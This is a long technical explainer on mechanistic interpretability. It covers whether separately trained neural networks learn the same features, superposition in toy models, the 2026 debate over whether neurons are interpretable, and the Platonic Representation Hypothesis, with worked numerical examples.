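# Feature universality and conceptual generality in neural network representations

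## What features are, and what it means for them to be universal or general

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into outputs, such as labels or the next word. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but not what the network learns to detect. Mechanistic interpretability is a research field that tries to find this out by studying the internal workings of trained networks.

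Feature universality is the claim that separately trained networks encode the same properties of their inputs in the same way. Conceptual generality is the claim that one network uses a single internal feature for a concept across many languages, formats and contexts. For example, the same feature would represent largeness in English, French and Chinese. Either claim could be true without the other.

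### Layers, neurons and activations

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are the layer's activations. For example, a late layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 4,096 neurons, so it turns each photograph into 4,096 numbers. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

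A layer's representation is the way its activations encode its inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Researchers can then compare two networks by running the same thousand photographs through both and comparing the resulting tables.

Most large language models are transformers. They process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Studies of language models often take activations from the residual stream at one layer and one token.

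### Features as directions

The simplest guess is that each neuron represents one thing, and some neurons nearly do. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. They all respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one detector, that detector gradually stopped responding and the one for the next orientation started. They also set weights by hand to detect curves, and these artificial detectors behaved much like the originals.

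Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that cats and cars have in common. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions.

Polysemantic neurons pushed researchers from single neurons towards directions in activation space. A direction is a recipe for combining neurons: so much of this one, so much of that one. To measure how strongly an input points along it, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its share in the recipe and adds up the products. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode features in this way. In symbols,

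h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where h is the list of activations, each φ is the direction of one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature in the current input. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) offers the word "Paris" as an illustration: its activations could be a sum of directions for France, capital cities and art, with no contribution from baseball.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, on which some features are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The problem with the weak version is that no counterexample can refute it, because its defenders can always reply that the feature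 in question is not one of the "some".

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose making each claim about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of inputs. An experiment on a network trained to play the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers fitted linear readouts, or probes, to the network's activations to predict the colour of the stone on each square. The probes were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. When the probes instead predicted whether each stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 percent. The low accuracy for colour, which had looked like a failure of the hypothesis, was due to a badly chosen feature.

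A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations along the direction and check whether the output changes as predicted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes both tests in its definition of a feature, which must predict the presence of a concept and also affect behaviour connected with it. Much of the literature uses the term more loosely, for a neuron, a direction or a node in a larger mechanism, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) documents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that "feature" can also mean either the internal pattern or the thing it stands for. This second ambiguity matters for universality because two networks can both encode curves with quite different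 patterns.

### Where the question came from

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) posed the question in roughly its present form in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four AlexNet-type networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and reached nearly equal accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. The researchers then looked for pairs of neurons, one from each of two networks, whose activations rose and fell together over the same images.

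Many neurons in one network had a near-perfect match in the other, but in the first layer, 17 percent had no match with a correlation above 0.5. In the next four layers, the figures were 37, 63, 92 and 75 percent.

A neuron may have no counterpart in another network because the networks learned different things, or because they learned the same things but spread them over their neurons differently. To test whether one network's space was a rotated version of the other's, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that kept the sums short. On average, about five neurons were enough in the first layer, and two or three in the second. The method worked poorly for deeper layers, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand. They concluded that small groups of neurons in different networks span the same subspaces,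 while the individual neurons within each group differ.

*Zoom In* gave the question the name "universality" five years later. It made three claims, all of which it labelled speculative, and the last was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues described their evidence, which came from low-level vision, as "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and had seen some low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places.

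They were also wary of the existing correlational evidence, because the activations of a fur detector and a dog-body detector will rise and fall together over most photographs even though the two are different features. Much larger comparisons have followed, including *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which breaks the representations of 162 vision models into interpretable dimensions and reports that many recur, although convergence remains "far from complete".

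### What a rotation changes

The rotation Li and colleagues had in mind is easiest to see with two neurons. Suppose neuron 1 of network A responds to fur with activation x, and neuron 2 responds to wheels with activation y. Network B computes the same two numbers, then rotates the point (x, y) by about 53 degrees to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

| Photograph | Activations in A | Activations in B |
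|---|---|---|
| Dog | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Car | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| Dog in a car | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |
| Empty field | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

No single neuron in B detects fur. Neuron 2 gives 4 for the dog and 3 for the car, rather like the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. Neuron 1 goes up for the dog and down for the car.

The distance between any two photographs is the same in both networks, just as turning a sheet of paper doesn't change the distances between the dots on it. In A, the dog and the car are √(5² + 5²) = √50 apart, or about 7.07. In B their coordinates differ by 7 and 1, so the distance is √(7² + 1²), which is also √50. The dog and the dog in a car are 5 apart in both networks. B also has the fur feature, as a direction. In B, 0.6 times neuron 1 plus 0.8 times neuron 2 gives 5, 0, 5 and 0 for the four photographs, the same values as A's fur neuron.

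Rotation can disrupt neuron matching more than this two-dimensional example shows. Over these four photographs, A's fur neuron still has a correlation of 0.8 with B's neuron 2, which would have passed the threshold of 0.5. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated and equally variable neurons, a rotation can spread every feature evenly across the neurons and reduce all the correlations to a magnitude of 0.1.

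If B's next layer begins by turning the plane back, the two networks also give identical outputs. Whether A and B are the same therefore depends on which differences one ignores. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim of sameness is incomplete until it names the transformations that count as mere changes of description. One example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 claim that increasingly capable networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality. They argue that nobody can assess whether it is true until its proponents specify those transformations.

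Between the two halves of a transformer's feed-forward block, a simple function acts on each neuron separately (in the original design, it sets negative numbers to zero). Rotating the activations just before that step would change the result, so individual neurons are meaningful there. Barez and colleagues contrast this with the residual stream, where no operation singles out the neuron axes and a feature may lie along any direction.

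### Grades of universality

Claims of universality range from strict to loose, and the evidence for one grade seldom carries over to a stricter one.

| Grade | What has to agree | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Same neuron | Each neuron has a counterpart that responds to the same inputs | The order of the neurons |
| Same direction after a rotation | One rotation carries the features of one network onto those of the other | Which neurons carry a feature |
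| Same distances | Every pair of inputs lies equally far apart in both networks | Rotations, reflections and shifts of the whole space |
| Same neighbours | Each input has the same other inputs closest to it | Overall scale as well, and the layout of distant inputs |
| Same algorithm | The same steps lead from input to output | How activations encode each step |
| Same input-output behaviour | The outputs | Everything inside |

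The second and third grades coincide when the match is perfect, because two sets of points with identical pairwise distances differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift. In practice, matches are imperfect and the two grades differ. One direction may recur while the rest of the space does not, and distances can be compared between layers of different widths without aligning the layers first.

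Another common standard fits awkwardly into the ranking. It treats two representations as the same if an invertible linear map, which may stretch the space as well as turn it, converts one into the other. For example, multiplying neuron 2 of network A by ten puts the dog in a car, which had been equally far from the dog and the car, ten times closer to the car than to the dog. Fur and wheels are still as easy to read off as before. One argument for ignoring such stretching is that the next layer can always undo it. Klabunde and colleagues record two objections. Training is sensitive to stretching even if the final function is not, and when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, practically any two representations count as the same under this standard.

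Barez and colleagues define weak universality as networks learning the same algorithm, and strong universality as their representations also converging. They judge the weak form better supported, but a network may not have one identifiable algorithm to compare. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a tiny network that computes XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The study tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both in the same network.

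Behaviour is the loosest grade of similarity, since networks that behave the same way can have very different internal representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network, a model simple enough to solve exactly. One solution places items correctly in a hierarchy while its hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant. The same hidden representation can also support different functions. Networks that must withstand noise in their weights have less freedom, because their representations have to reflect the task.

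Exact agreement in behaviour can constrain representations more tightly. According to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), if two models of a certain broad class assign identical probabilities to all outputs, and the outputs are varied enough, the representations from which they compute those probabilities match up to an invertible linear map. But separately trained models almost never agree exactly, and near-agreement is a much weaker constraint. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have dissimilar representations.

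These different standards help explain why the literature contains confident findings both for and against universality. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) attributes much of the apparent conflict to drastic differences in the studies' scope and in what they count as equivalent.

### Universal, general and abstract

A feature can be universal without being broad or abstract. Suppose every language model had a feature for "¿", the mark that opens a question in Spanish. The feature would be universal but narrow, active only in Spanish and a few related languages, and it would respond to a printed character. A comma detector would be broader, since commas appear in many languages and in computer code, but it would also respond to a printed character. Curve detectors, which recur across four architectures and respond to the shape of an edge, are a real example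 of universality without abstractness.

A feature could also be general without being universal. For example, one training run might produce a single feature for questions in all languages, while a second run, starting from different random weights, produces a separate one for each language.

An abstract concept captures what varied instances have in common and applies to new instances whatever their surface form. A feature can be active in many places without representing such a concept. For example, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is active for very different photographs that have no such common element. Barez and colleagues use the word "bank" to illustrate that a concept stays the same across contexts, while a word's meaning can change. A feature that responded only to the spelling of "bank" would be active in texts about both rivers and loans, even though the word means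 something different in each.

Agreement between networks also does not reveal what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue this using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In the puzzle, an internal state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and never be wrong. Finding the same state in a second network would not settle which, because that network could respond identically in every case, including to the horses. Landau and Keren suggest looking instead at how later parts of the system use the state, and at whether it contributes to success or failure in some task.

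## How networks compress many features into few dimensions

A layer with 4,096 neurons has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. Photographs and text have many more properties than that, so a network that kept all its features at right angles could not represent most of them. In superposition, the directions overlap instead. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the readouts for overlapping features pick up some of it too.

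Superposition matters for universality because two networks could store the same features but pack them differently. It also matters for generality, because a shortage of dimensions favors using one feature in many contexts.

### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the problem in a very small network. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network compresses the list to m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

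h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and column i is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how strongly h points along each direction. The bias b adds a fixed number to each result, and ReLU sets negative results to zero.

The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew the true features. Each feature had a fixed probability of being absent, called its sparsity, and when present it had a random strength between 0 and 1. Each also had an importance, which was the weight on the squared error in reconstructing it. For a classifier that tells dog breeds apart, floppy ears would be an important feature. In text, a reference to Martin Luther King would be sparse, since few tokens refer to him.

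In one experiment, the network had 20 features to store in five dimensions, and each feature was 30 percent less important than the one before. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important ones, each in its own direction, and left out the other 15. As the features became sparser, it began to store more of them by putting pairs in opposite directions, starting with the less important ones. At high sparsity, all the features overlapped. A version without the ReLU stored only the top five, however sparse the features were.

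### When an extra feature is worth storing

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store only the first feature, or it can store one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. With the second method and no bias, the network reconstructs either feature perfectly when it occurs alone, because ReLU removes the negative number at the other output. When both occur at full strength, they cancel and the network outputs zero for both.

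Suppose the two features are equally important and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. Dropping the second feature and always outputting its average gives a mean squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both gives an error of p²/3, because errors arise only when both features are present. If p is 10 percent, dropping the second feature produces about nine times as much error as storing both. If both features are always present, storing both produces four times as much error as dropping one. The two methods have equal error when p is about 57 percent.

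The break-even point also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the network gains little by storing it but still distorts the first whenever both are active. Storing the second feature then helps overall only if p is below 16 percent. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance, and found that the networks switched abruptly from one solution to another, like a phase change in physics.

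*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model but makes all features equally important. The network may still leave some features out, depending on the data and on its width. If the features are also equally frequent and unrelated to each other, which ones it leaves out must depend on chance events in training, such as the random starting weights.

### Five features in two dimensions

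Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them in two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon, with about 72 degrees between neighbouring features.

Suppose every direction in the pentagon has a squared length of 1.447 and every output has a bias of −0.447. When only feature 1 is active, at full strength, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Each of its two neighbours receives 1.447 × cos 72°, or 0.447, which the bias cancels. The other two receive 1.447 × cos 144°, or −1.171, and ReLU sets them to zero, so the reconstruction is exact.

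| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at half strength | 0.276 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row, where features 1 and 3 are both active, is the worst case. Feature 1 adds 1.447 to its own output, but feature 3 subtracts 1.171 and the bias subtracts another 0.447. The sum is negative, so feature 1's output is zero, and so is feature 3's for the same reason. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.447 from each and keeps 0.447 after the bias. The network therefore outputs only a weak feature 2, which was absent from the input.

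This packing works only when features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present half the time, independently of the others, 84 percent of inputs with at least one feature have two or more. That share falls to 20 percent if each feature is present 10 percent of the time, and to 2 percent if each is present 1 percent of the time.

Interference also appears in the weights. In the pentagon, WᵀW contains a positive connection of 0.447 between dogs and violins, although the two are unrelated in the data. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats such connections as a central obstacle to describing a whole network's circuits, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example.

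### How many features fit

In a space of many dimensions, directions drawn at random are nearly at right angles. The overlap between two of them, measured as the cosine of the angle, is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or 0.016, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the two-dimensional pentagon. The number of directions that can stay within a fixed limit on overlap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

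A network cannot use all of this room, because small overlaps between feature directions add up. If 100 features are active at full strength along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the interference at any one readout is typically about 10/64, or 0.16, of the signal. If 4,096 features are active, the interference is about as large as the signal.

The number of features a layer can hold also depends on how the network reads them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of readout. For a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number of features active at once. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations need a width roughly proportional to that number. A single layer cannot run such a search because it applies only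 one linear map and one simple function.

Computing with compressed features is harder than storing them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a toy network can calculate absolute values in superposition. But Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

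### Measuring compression in trained networks

In a real network nobody knows the true features, so nobody can simply count them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They add up how strongly each entry is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries. This gives each entry a share pᵢ. From the shares they calculate

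F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the activity is spread, and F is the effective number of features. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. For example, five entries with equal shares count as five features, so in a layer of two neurons the measure is 2.5. If one entry has half the activity and the other four have an eighth each, F is 4 and the measure is 2. When the measure is above 1, Bereska and colleagues call the compression lossy, because the features inevitably interfere with each other.

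In toy models, where the amount of superposition was known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks had no more effective features than neurons, probably because their inputs were not sparse. The measure fell sharply when a network went abruptly from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, it peaked in the early feed-forward layers and then declined.

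The study also tested the hypothesis that overlapping features make networks easy to fool with slightly altered inputs. If so, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. It did when tasks were hard or capacity was limited, but when tasks were easy and capacity was ample, the number of effective features could rise as the network became more robust. Superposition therefore cannot fully explain this vulnerability.

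These numbers depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's features. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature into several entries, which would inflate F. Bereska and colleagues found that their measure stabilised as the dictionary grew, as long as they penalised activity suitably. This makes the problem less serious, but an estimate of F still reflects only what one method finds.

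### Features that need several dimensions

These counts assume that each feature is a single direction, but some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions. The seven points resemble the toy network's pentagon, but their arrangement has a different explanation. The toy network's features had no natural order, whereas Monday lies next to Tuesday because the days follow each other. Counting the days as seven features in two dimensions implies heavy superposition, while counting them as one circular feature implies none. The numbers of points and dimensions are not enough to decide which count is right, though a meaningful order is evidence for the second.

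Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, treats such circles as a fairly mild problem because a linear readout can still decode them. Hewitt's experiments raise a harder problem. They use steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a network's activations to change its output. Hewitt trained one vector that induced four different tasks at four different strengths, and two others that each induced one task but, when added together, induced an unrelated third task.

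In the toy model, h is a sum of feature directions, so scaling up a direction should strengthen its feature, and adding two directions should represent both features. Hewitt's vectors break both rules, but Hewitt trained them to do so. This result shows that networks can respond to directions in complicated ways, but it doesn't show that they encode ordinary features this way.

### What compression implies for universality and generality

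In the toy model, sparsity and importance largely determine which features the network stores. Both depend on the data and the task, which suggests that two networks trained on the same data will store mostly the same features. For real networks this is only an inference, because nobody has a list of the true features and their importance. The inference can also be circular, depending on how a feature is defined. Elhage and colleagues had in mind any property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, and features defined this way recur by definition.

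The data leave the placement of features much more open. In the toy model, rotating all the columns of W together does not change WᵀW or any output, so the data cannot favour one orientation over another. We can safely infer that the random seed decides the orientation.

A rotation would be harmless, but the order of the features can differ too. Five interchangeable features can be arranged around a pentagon in 12 orders that no rotation or reflection turns into each other, and all 12 work equally well. In the example above, an input with only dogs and an input with only snow are 2.29 apart. In a network where dogs and snow were neighbours, they would be 1.41 apart. The two networks would have the same features but would look different in a comparison of pairwise distances.

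Real features are rarely interchangeable, which should reduce the freedom in how networks arrange them. In the pentagon, two neighbours at full strength produce a total squared error of 0.4 when they occur together, while two features that are not neighbours produce 2.2. If dogs and snow often appeared in the same photographs, training would therefore favour making them neighbours in every network. The toy model cannot show how much the data determine the arrangement in a large network.

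Compression also gives a reason to expect general features. Suppose a network has to represent 1,000 concepts in ten languages. It needs 10,000 features if each concept has a separate feature in each language, but only 1,010 if the languages share concept features and each language has one feature of its own. The number of features active at once hardly changes, since a French sentence with five concepts activates five features under the first scheme and six under the second.

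This argument is also an inference. The toy model does not test it, because the features were fixed in advance and the network had no way to merge them. Sharing also has a drawback, because a feature used for ten languages is active more often than one used only for French and so has more chances to interfere with other features.

### Cammarata's case against the classic evidence

Superposition became the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons partly because of examples from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind those examples, rejected that explanation in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence and can study most neurons directly.

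One of the examples was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network stored the car in a combination of these neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Cammarata also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary.

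Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which had seemed a clear sign that the layer packed many features into few dimensions. Cammarata attributes the difficulty to problems with the architecture, made worse by weak tools. Engineers have since found changes that help deep layers learn. With these changes and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

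Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, which gives more direct evidence about superposition. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had neurons for specific cars. If networks combine unrelated features when they lack the capacity to represent them separately, the small versions should instead have had many neurons that mixed unrelated features.

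This is good evidence that superposition is not the only way a network can handle a shortage of dimensions. It is consistent with the toy model, whose features were independent of each other and so had no broader category to merge into. When features are related, merging them may be more efficient than overlapping them. This also means that a broad feature can be a sign of low capacity.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. The audits found that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

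Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures depend on the minimum activation that counts and on what qualifies as a single job. The second choice matters a lot because, according to the essay, neurons grow from one meaning into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might well call it polysemantic.

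### Testing the claim

Shi and colleagues published their survey in September 2026, before the essay, so it does not respond to Cammarata, but their definition helps separate superposition from polysemanticity. Features are in superposition when their directions overlap but a decoder can still recover each feature with acceptable accuracy, whereas a neuron is polysemantic when it responds to more than one feature. In the rotated network, one neuron responded to both fur and wheels even though the two feature directions were at right angles, so it was polysemantic without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other sources of the same confusion, such as features that do not correspond to directions at all. Cammarata could therefore be right about every neuron in InceptionV1, and superposition could still occur elsewhere.

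Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. On this view, neurons can be readable even though the stream that connects them is compressed.

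Several studies have tested how well neurons themselves describe a model's computation. Months before the essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in these groups, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

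Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to the neuron's topic. A harder test was to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token and substitute the predictions for the real values. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

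*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most direct reply, and it is sceptical. It repeated the test of switching off weak activations on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error each time. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The companion paper had also left out of its test one group of neurons that is active for every token. With that group included, the same rule kept about 18 percent of the model's active neurons, rather than the 7.8 percent the paper reported.

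A computation that involves 286,000 neurons is hard to follow even if every neuron has a clear label. That makes networks hard to understand, but it doesn't show whether individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined this more directly by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer. This is evidence against arbitrary packing, because a neuron always writes along the same line, and one that stored two unrelated features in the same direction along that line would tend to write both whenever it fired.

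A neuron's consistent output may be only weak evidence that it represents a single concept. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which have only the name in common.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides older evidence for the other side, finding that neurons explain AlexNet less well than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. But AlexNet dates from 2012, and part of Cammarata's claim is that newer architectures are cleaner. According to the same news summary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update on the big picture, and Cammarata agreed that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

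The dispute affects what we should expect when we compare networks. If features share neurons only because they seldom interfere, a network could have packed them in many almost equally good ways, and we have little reason to expect a second network to group them the same way. If neurons start with one meaning and extend to related ones, their groupings reflect the data and are more likely to recur. We can't test whether they recur by studying a single model.

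## Theoretical arguments for and against convergence

The toy model of superposition leaves the arrangement of features largely undetermined, but several theories predict that large networks will have more similar representations. The best known is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Training data correspond to the shadows, and the world to the objects that cast them.

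Huh and colleagues compare networks using a kernel, a table with a similarity score for every pair of inputs. Each score is the dot product of the network's activations for the two inputs, computed by multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding the results. Rotating the activations does not change the kernel, just as it does not change the distances between them.

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that capable networks come to represent their inputs alike, and that what they share reflects the probabilities of events in the world that produced the data. The first part could be true without the second, for example if all the networks had the same bias. Separately from their theoretical arguments, Huh and colleagues measured growing agreement among vision and language models, though *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes how far that agreement extends beyond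 nearest neighbours.

### Three arguments and their premises

The first argument for convergence, from Huh and colleagues, is that networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. A representation that is good enough for ten tasks is also good enough for any five of them, so adding tasks can only rule out candidate representations. More data has the same effect, and Huh and colleagues count predicting the next word as many tasks at once.

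This argument holds only if the surviving representations resemble each other. If new tasks eliminate 98 of 100 candidates, the remaining two could still be the most different pair among the original 100. No task can eliminate rotated copies of a representation, so rotated copies must also count as the same representation. The tasks must be broad as well. Huh and colleagues accept that a system that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

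The second argument is about capacity. If there is one best representation, two small networks may be unable to compute it and learn different approximations, while two large ones can both reach it. This requires that a single optimum exists, that different objectives share it, and that training finds it. The two-layer linear networks of Braun and colleagues fail the first condition, because they have many optimal solutions with different hidden activations. When there are many optima, a larger network may simply have more of them.

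The third argument, simplicity, addresses this problem. Training favours simple ways of fitting the data, and Huh and colleagues argue that this bias grows with model size. Engineers add some of the bias deliberately, for example by penalising large weights, and some arises on its own. The argument assumes that the simplest fit is nearly unique and that different architectures agree on what is simple. The second assumption may not hold, because a function that takes few weights in one architecture may take many in another.

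To conclude that networks' preference for simple solutions leads them to represent reality, one must also assume that the world itself is simple. Huh and colleagues cite scientists' view that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. The forum essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* objects to treating a preference for simple solutions as a guide to truth.

### An idealised world where networks agree

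Huh and colleagues also describe a world in which convergence follows mathematically. Events happen one after another, and each modality records them in its own form, such as pictures or words. A contrastive learner has to distinguish genuine pairs of observations, which occurred close together in time, from random pairs. It assigns each observation a vector f, and the dot product of two vectors is its estimate of the log odds that the pair is genuine.

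The solution involves pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability that a genuine pair consists of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are their overall frequencies. PMI is zero if a and b occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. Since random pairs contain a and b with probability P(a) P(b), the ratio in the brackets shows how much more likely this combination is among genuine pairs. The best possible learner therefore has

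f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

where the constant c depends on the proportion of genuine pairs in the training data.

Suppose the world has three kinds of event, and we count 32 genuine pairs:

| | Rain | Umbrella | Beach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Umbrella | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Beach | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

If the events were independent, rain would be followed by an umbrella in 8/32 × 8/32 = 2/32 of pairs. The actual share is 3/32, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585. For rain and the beach, the expected share is 4/32 and the actual share is 1/32, so the PMI is −2. The PMI of rain with itself is 1, and that of the beach with itself is 0.807.

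These values determine the distances between the vectors. The squared distance between a and b is f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2 f(a)·f(b), and the constant c cancels. Rain and umbrella are √(1 + 1 − 1.17) = 0.91 apart, and rain and beach are √(1 + 0.807 + 4) = 2.41 apart.

A second learner trains on the narrator's words. If words and events correspond one to one, the table of counts is the same as for the pictures except for its labels. The distances between words are then exactly the same as those between pictures, although neither learner has seen the other's data.

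The result depends on several assumptions:

- The world consists of discrete events, and each observation corresponds to exactly one event, without noise or loss.
- Both learners use this kind of contrastive objective, with the same definition of "close together in time".
- Both have enough data and training to reach the best solution.
- Vectors with the required dot products exist.

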